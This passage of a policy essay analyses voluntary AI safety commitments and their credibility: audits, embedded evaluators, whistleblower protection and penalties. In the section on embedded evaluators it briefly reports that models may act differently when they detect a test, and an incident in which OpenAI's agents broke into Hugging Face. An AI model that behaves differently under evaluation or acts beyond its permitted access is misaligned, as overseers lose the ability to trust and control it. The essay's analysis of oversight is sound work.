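| 29 August | Told journalists that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, was among the testers |

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind signed by about 60 British parliamentarians, accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". Google DeepMind responded in its August statement to TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had undergone rigorous safety checks.

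The Seoul text supports some of the critics' complaints better than others. Paragraph I requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and a late report doesn't show that the testing was late. PauseAI itself claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this paragraph.

The signatories also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but the text sets no deadline. Google's three-week delay therefore broke with industry custom more than with the wording. Its excuse that the model was "experimental" was still poor. As PauseAI UK argue, a model that anyone on the internet can use has been deployed, whatever its label. People face the same risks from an experimental model as from a finished one.

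The complaint about paragraph VIII is the strongest. It requires companies to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risks, "if at all". According to PauseAI, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions in April about whether the British institute had tested the model, and published several documents before answering. Google could argue that paragraph VIII asks for a general explanation, not one for every model, and that paragraph VII allows some secrecy about sensitive commercial information. But confirming that a government body took part reveals little to competitors. Google's silence until August looks like a breach of paragraph VIII, though the lack of a deadline leaves room for dispute. Its August statement only partly repaired the breach, because Google did not explain what the institute had tested or when.

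Google's conduct wasn't unusual. Nolan reports that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief and also drew criticism. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, though, Google announced no change of policy. It maintained that it was keeping its commitments, and any outsiders who learned otherwise did so from reporters and campaigners who compared dates.

### Weaker wording and weaker conduct

A company can relax its policy without relaxing its precautions. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it dropped the pledge to pause. To them, the revision seems to weaken only Anthropic's commitment to add stronger safeguards later. Conversely, Google published less than expected about a model while its Seoul promise stayed the same.

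A dramatic change in wording may also have only a small effect on a forecast. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under the old policy. An observer who put the chance of a pause at 15% before the change and 10% after it would have lowered their estimate by only 5 percentage points, even though an apparent promise had disappeared. Someone who had taken the old pledge literally would have lowered theirs far more.

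Weaker wording still matters because it reduces the consequences of weaker conduct later. Under the old policy, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have brought Anthropic public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. Williams and Freund expect a milder reaction to a published report that admits to a high risk and defends going ahead. In the model described earlier, this milder reaction is a smaller penalty for exposure.

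### The departures from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Seoul page records no departures, so evidence of what exits reveal must come from elsewhere. The United Nations convened the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021. According to MIT Sloan, its members pledged to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set intermediate targets for 2030 or sooner. In *Tracking the Net Zero Banking Alliance*, Aubineau counts 146 banks from 44 countries, with about 41% of the world's banking assets.

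#### Members lent like other banks

Sastry, Marques-Ibanez and Verner (2024), in *Business as Usual*, examined bank lending in 19 European countries. The largest banks and those already doing the most business in polluting industries were more likely to make climate commitments, much as dirtier chemical firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Making a commitment raised a bank's rating for environmental and social responsibility, so banks received part of the reward before they had done much to keep their commitments.

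The members did lend less to the industries they had targeted, such as oil, gas and transport. The Japan Times (2024) reports a fall of 20% since 2018. But lending by banks without the commitment fell by the same amount. A bank could therefore report real progress towards its target even though membership had changed nothing.

The researchers also tested a common defence of continued lending, that banks can do more good by keeping polluting customers and pressing them to improve. A later version of *Business as Usual* found that members' borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or cut their verified emissions. Members didn't finance more renewable energy projects either. The estimates are precise enough to rule out even moderate effects, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the result.

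#### What leaving revealed

The alliance then lost members quickly. The sustainability news site Trellis reports that major American banks left and that the alliance had already weakened its binding commitments. The alliance suspended its activities after losing 20 members and facing hostility from Washington, according to Trellis' *With a key alliance in limbo, banks are risking ‘zombie’ net-zero targets*. In October 2025 the remaining members voted to end the membership body, and it closed.

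In the decay model, withdrawals made the list more accurate because only companies that weren't adhering withdrew. The banks' departures probably improved accuracy much less, because American members faced political pressure whether or not they were meeting their targets. The lending study can't settle this because it covers lending in Europe, while most of the attention went to banks leaving in the United States. It provides no evidence that the banks that left had been lending differently from those that stayed.

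The exits did show how much the banks that left valued the label. While membership was popular, banks that cared about the climate and banks that wanted a better rating both had reason to join. Once membership brought political trouble, the banks that had joined for the rating had little reason to stay. Leaving is therefore some evidence that a bank had joined for the reputation, but it isn't conclusive, because a bank that still meant to meet its targets might also have left to avoid a fight with its own government.

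By the same reasoning, an American bank under pressure would have shown more commitment by staying than it had by joining. A European bank that stayed showed less than an American one would have, since Washington had less power over it. After the closure, no bank could distinguish itself by staying.

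## How to make a signature more credible

A government that organises a shared framework can't control how politics will later affect the list of signatories, but it can influence the terms. It can work on four things: how clearly the text states each promise, how likely outsiders are to see a breach, how much a breach would hurt the company, and whether the list shows who is still keeping the promise. The second and third are *q* and *F* in the earlier model of signing. In that model, a company that plans to cheat declines to sign only if *q* × *F* exceeds the benefit of signing, so even a very large penalty won't deter it if nobody will ever discover the breach.

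### A testable version of a vague promise

In the seventh of the 2023 White House commitments, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. The same sentence covers safety research, privacy, children and the risks of AI in general. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show the company had reached it. The seventh commitment has neither, so they had to write their own yes-or-no questions before they could score anyone. With an owner, a date and required evidence, the promise about trust and safety teams might read:

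> The head of trust and safety may delay the release of any new model by up to 30 days. The company will not release a model until the head has recorded a decision in writing. By 31 January each year, the company will publish how many models it released, how many the head delayed and how many times the chief executive overruled a delay. An outside auditor will compare these figures with the company's release records.

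Outsiders could tell that a company had broken this version of the promise if it published no figures in January, or if an auditor reported a release without a written decision. The new version is also narrower than the original. A company could keep it while halving the team's budget or appointing a head who approves everything. The published figures give some protection against such a head, since people would question one who had approved 40 releases and delayed none. Any precise promise leaves gaps like these, and its drafters have to decide which ones are worth closing with another clause.

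Precise wording also makes it easier to see which companies a promise suits. This promise would mean little to a company that releases no models of its own. Wang and colleagues want commitments tailored to each company's place in the industry. They note that the later White House commitments of 2024, on combating image-based sexual abuse, include some of their recommendations.

### The Accord's first deadlines

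The September text of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence set no dates for its four layers of controls and audits. The White House announced several milestones after members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories on 3 December 2026. CNA (2026) quotes most of the White House's statement. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, has fuller wording on one point.

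| Deadline | Milestone | The least that would meet it | What should persuade an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Giving an existing team a new title | A named head who can order fixes and report directly to the board |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract of any scope | The auditor's name, the controls it will examine, who pays it and who decides what it publishes |
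| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for controls that monitor models' alignment | A page of intentions with distant dates | A date for each control, and a public explanation if one slips |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | An unpublished document that the company wrote for itself | Published standards with a measurable level for each control |
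| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance | An attempt to arrange a meeting | The date, the members' names and the problems they found |

A company can miss the end-of-January date for its board committee's meeting without breaking its word, because it promised only to aim for that date. The timetable also leaves the committee little to review. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month to examine the controls, and the minimum standards are due on the same day as the review of compliance. In its first meetings, the committee will probably establish whether the controls exist. That is a reasonable start, but evidence that they work won't be available until the first full audit.

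The auditor deadline demands little of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that had talked most about outside evaluation. Anthropic had named three evaluators by 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four on 16 November. The deadline is a better test of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, although Google and Meta had let METR, a research non-profit, assess them earlier in the year. The Accord, as quoted by The Western Journal, requires the auditor to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". This is different from testing a model for dangerous abilities, so a company that presents a model tester as its auditor may still have controls that no outsider has examined.

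The December meeting added a group of officials who ask about progress, which the 2023 commitments lack. Trump had called the Accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The reports of the December meeting mention no penalty for missing a date. Even without a penalty, the White House could make the milestones more useful by publishing which companies met each deadline, and on what evidence, the day after it passes.

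### Progress reports and outside audits

Four methods can raise the chance that outsiders see a breach. They differ in the access they need and in who pays.

| Method | Access it needs | Who pays | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress report | None beyond what the company publishes | The company | The company leaves out bad news |
| Outside audit | Records, procedures and interviews | Usually the company | The auditor wants the next contract, or has only weak procedures to check |
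| Embedded evaluator | Unreleased models, training data and staff, for months | The company, or the evaluator's donors | The company withholds evidence or controls the report |
| Whistleblower protection | None, since employees already have it | The company funds a reporting channel, and the state enforces the law | Employees fear dismissal, or don't know what the company promised |

A progress report takes the least effort of these measures and is the easiest to slant. It works best if all the signatories answer the same questions on the same date, because readers can then see which answers are missing.

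Outside audits should be harder for a company to slant than its own reports. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program made outside certification compulsory in 2005, which offers a way to test this, but few studies cover the years since. Around the same time, the trade association also began publishing more about members' safety and environmental results, so any improvement after 2005 may be only partly due to the audits.

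An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives firmer evidence on whether it matters who hires the auditor. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year trial of a system that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

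The auditors in Gujarat had a legal limit and instruments to measure compliance with it. AI auditors mostly have neither, but the way the Gujarat auditors were paid would be easier to copy. The Accord's signatories could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors. The Accord now leaves each company to find its own.

### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do harm while only its developer is using it, and some risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company monitors every place where the model runs. Models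 may also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, cites the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before there was a final version to test.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators this kind of access at Anthropic. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Amodei said the evaluators' job would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments", which an outsider can't do from a list of signatories.

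Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's four assessors include Apollo, METR and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting voluntarily, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

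OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The Accord requires an independent auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify a level of access, so Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may well have met it. If the arrangement stays as it is, OpenAI will be able to use a weak shared framework to be judged by an easier promise than the one its chief executive made two weeks before. OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase, so it's too early to say that it has abandoned the stronger pledge.

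#### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic's own criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It is doubtful that Accenture meets them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Several evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone embedded in an AI company should have no other large commercial ties to it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fee, but a harsh report could damage a partnership from which it hopes to earn much more.

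METR avoids most of this problem. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and it needs access from them to do its work, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Its record suggests that it is still willing to criticize them. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Anthropic later gave METR more access, which is a better sign than its written criteria.

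#### Who controls the report

In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The report relies on two unnamed people, one of whom said Anthropic's position in some of its talks appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

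Anthropic replied that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Parts of an evaluator's report could help a rival or an attacker, so a company has good reasons to keep them secret. But the facts that reveal a model's risks are often the ones a rival would want. Giving the company a right to approve the report is worse than giving it a right to redact, because readers can see a redaction but never learn of a report that the company refused to approve. A shared framework could allow redactions only for reasons listed in advance, and let the evaluator state how much each redaction matters.

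### METR's review inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 shows that an outsider with deep access can learn a lot, but the public may see little of it. METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and whether its use of AI in its own research was the cause.

METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff survey results, and held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive. METR published its report on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for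 most of the acceleration.

METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. As Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes the terms, METR's only recourse was to disclose what access it had received, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them. Some of the most important ones did. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

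Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument, because even a company that cared only about safety would have reason to make it. But a company might also redact these details just to protect its lead, and an outsider can't tell from the redactions which reason was decisive.

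METR's earlier reports show that redactions needn't be so damaging. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could tell readers that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can rely on that report almost as if nothing were missing. The November report requires more trust, although the statement about redactions at least makes that clear.

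The review was relevant to one of Anthropic's commitments, although it wasn't an audit of any signed commitment and McCandlish said it was separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish promised that the company would report where it stood against the policy. Without the review, outsiders would have had little basis for requesting that report.

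The finding embarrassed Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. It was less embarrassing to investors, who like to hear that a company is progressing quickly, and Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks later. So letting METR publish this result doesn't show that Anthropic would allow one that also hurt its business. The adverse review in May is better evidence on that point.

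Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state specific safety claims and the evaluator try to verify or falsify them. For a shared framework, those claims could be the promises in its text. Apollo warns that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

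Information about a company's conduct also has to lead to action. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a standard account of accountability in which outsiders can observe conduct, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. Embedded evaluators mainly provide the first of these. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants companies to have a duty to fix the problems testers find, and a channel for reporting failed checks to people outside the company.

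### Employees who report a breach

An employee already has the access that an evaluator must negotiate for, but has more to lose. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones.

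Outsiders can't tell who is right. But if employees believe Balesni, they will say less to the evaluators OpenAI has since invited in, and the evaluations will be worse whatever the reason for the dismissals.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff for reporting serious dangers or breaches of the law. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people within the company, but not to outside evaluators. A shared framework could fill this gap with a promise that staff may answer a named evaluator's questions without asking permission, and that the evaluator will report any attempt to stop them. The evaluator would also need to tell staff what the company had signed, since many of them may not know.

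### Making a breach expensive

Several laws already penalise some broken AI promises, but none covers all of a shared framework. Other remedies exist only in other industries or as proposals.

| Source of the loss | Status for AI companies | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| US deception law | In force | A misleading public claim that matters to consumers |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Breaking a published safety framework, or making a materially false statement about following it |
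| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Breaching the Act's own duties |
| US securities law | In force | A materially misleading statement to investors |
| Contract with arbitration | Proposal, based on garment factories | Breaking the contract |
| Forfeited deposit | Proposal | A finding of breach by an agreed judge |

When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a broken promise as deception, the first case commonly ends in an order governing the company's conduct, and the large fines come if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. The FTC opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers in 2026, so a first order is more likely now than when most of the frameworks appeared.

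#### California's SB 53

SB 53 penalises breaches of a published safety framework. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek the fines.

The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company hadn't put in place. OpenAI denied any breach, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, but it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Although this is only an allegation, the dispute shows why a penalty depends on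 clear wording. If the wording is ambiguous, a company can contest what it promised before anyone assesses whether it complied.

California's SB 53 applies to a company's own safety policy and doesn't directly enforce a shared framework such as the Seoul commitments. A framework's organisers could still use the law by requiring each signatory to copy the shared promises into its published policy. A large developer that then broke one of those promises would risk a fine. It could still amend the policy, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

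#### Investors, contracts and deposits

The EU Code is the only one of the four shared frameworks with a law written to back it. Without such a law, organisers have to rely on investors or contracts.

Anthropic's shares have traded since 19 November 2026, as WPXI reports, so buyers who lose money after a misleading statement about its safety work may be able to sue. Courts are wary of such claims when the statement is vague. In 2017 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, who argued that the chief executive's misconduct had made the company's ethics code misleading. The court considered such a code inherently aspirational. Courts would probably treat "We are committed to safety" the same way, but they would not treat a false statement that an auditor had tested every control as aspirational.

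A contract can create a penalty where no law does. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings, and the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it failed to meet its obligations. The unions brought cases against two brands in 2016. Both brands settled, one of them for $2.3 million, most of it for factory repairs.

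The unions made this work because they represented the people at risk and, as signatories to the contract, could bring a case. An AI framework would need a signatory in a similar position. A government could sign, but a later one might lose interest. Large customers might have the motive and the money to bring a case. Rival developers would watch one another closely, though antitrust law may limit how far they can agree to punish each other.

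A deposit would avoid the need to collect money after a breach. Each company would pay a sum to an independent holder and lose it if an agreed judge found that it had broken its promise. In the earlier model, signing was worth $50 million, the chance of exposure was 10% and exposure cost $100 million. To deter the cheat, the total loss from exposure would have to be more than $500 million, so the deposit would have to be more than $400 million. If better auditing raised the chance of exposure to 40%, a deposit of just over $25 million would be enough.

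Another drawback of large deposits is that a judge may wrongly find a company in breach. The committed company in that example gains $20 million by signing, so with $500 million at stake it would refuse to sign if it saw more than a 4% chance of such a mistake. With $125 million at stake, it could tolerate a 16% chance. Organisers who want careful companies to sign should therefore improve detection before raising the penalty.

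#### Legal pressure and follow-through

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested whether legal pressure makes companies keep voluntary promises. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to policing their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a history of poor compliance were less likely to follow through.

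These results favour inspecting companies regularly after they sign, rather than threatening them into signing. A company that signs under a specific threat may only want the threat to go away. Inspectors were already enforcing a detailed law at the facilities, whereas no agency in the United States inspects AI developers as routinely. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement, so their findings are a poor argument for relying on a framework alone.

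### Keeping the list accurate

In the decay model, 34 of the 100 companies on an unchanged list of signatories were adhering after three years. A shared framework with an expiry date would force the other 66 to decide whether to sign again. The Bangladesh accord, for example, ran for five years, and brands then had to choose whether to sign a successor.

Renewal adds little credibility unless it requires more than another signature. Suppose 34 of 100 signatories adhere to the commitment, and all 34 renew, along with 90% of the rest, because signing again is easy. The new list has 93 names, and the chance that a company on it adheres has risen only from 34% to 37%. If renewal also requires an auditor's statement, which all 34 adhering companies but only a fifth of the others can obtain, the list shrinks to 47 names and the chance rises to 72%.

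Between renewals, readers need to know when a signatory changes the policy that gives its promise substance, and publishing the new version doesn't always tell them. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next of its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, before its models reached the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that Anthropic had begun using its third level without fully defining the fourth. The main version history didn't mention the change, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and said that the current one set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

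A better notice would list each promise a company had removed or weakened, with the old wording beside it. The organisers would link to the notice from the company's name. They could do this for every framework with very little effort, since it needs no new powers.

Removing a company is harder because someone has to accuse it. Responsible Care went a decade without expelling anyone for poor performance, and a government that removed a large developer would be publicly admitting that its own framework had failed. An automatic rule would avoid that decision: a company that hadn't filed an auditor's report within 90 days of the deadline would be listed as lapsed until it did. The rule would detect late paperwork more reliably than bad conduct, so the organisers would still need a way to hear complaints about companies that file on time.

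### Strict terms or a long list of names

Each of these remedies gives a company a reason not to sign. The White House Accord might have had fewer than six signatories if it had required a deposit and a right to publish without approval. If only the most careful companies accept a text, their signatures reveal a lot about them, but the text doesn't cover the other companies.

How much an organiser loses depends on what the reluctant companies would have done as signatories. Short and Toffel's finding about poor compliers suggests that the companies most in need of restraint are the least likely to keep a voluntary promise. Losing their signatures may therefore reduce safety less than it appears to. But even an unreliable signatory might have reported incidents that nobody else could see, and that information would be lost.

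Stricter liability can also weaken the promises companies make. The Hewlett-Packard decision gives lawyers reason to prefer a stated aspiration to a specific number, and the dispute over SB 53 may lead them to advise companies to cut from their policies any safeguard the law doesn't require. Legislators can limit this by prescribing what a policy must contain. An exception for honest mistakes, like the one in SB 53, also makes it safer for a company to be specific.

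After the Accord was signed, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that the only way to reduce AI's harms was through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. But a weak voluntary commitment may help bring such laws about. Companies promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 later made this a legal duty. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would do the same for embedded evaluators. The Accord acknowledges that its steps may one day belong in law.

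A weak commitment can also delay a law by leading legislators to think the problem is under control. It is more likely to help if it produces something a law can use, such as a standard form for incident reports or a group of experienced auditors, and if it expires before people get used to it.

Organisers can offer more than one level of strictness. The EU Code let xAI sign one chapter and refuse the others, and a future framework could pair a short common text with a stricter annex on audits, publication rights and penalties. Companies that wanted only to be on the list could sign just the common text. The organisers would publish the names of the annex's signatories separately, and a company that had signed only the common text would have to explain why.
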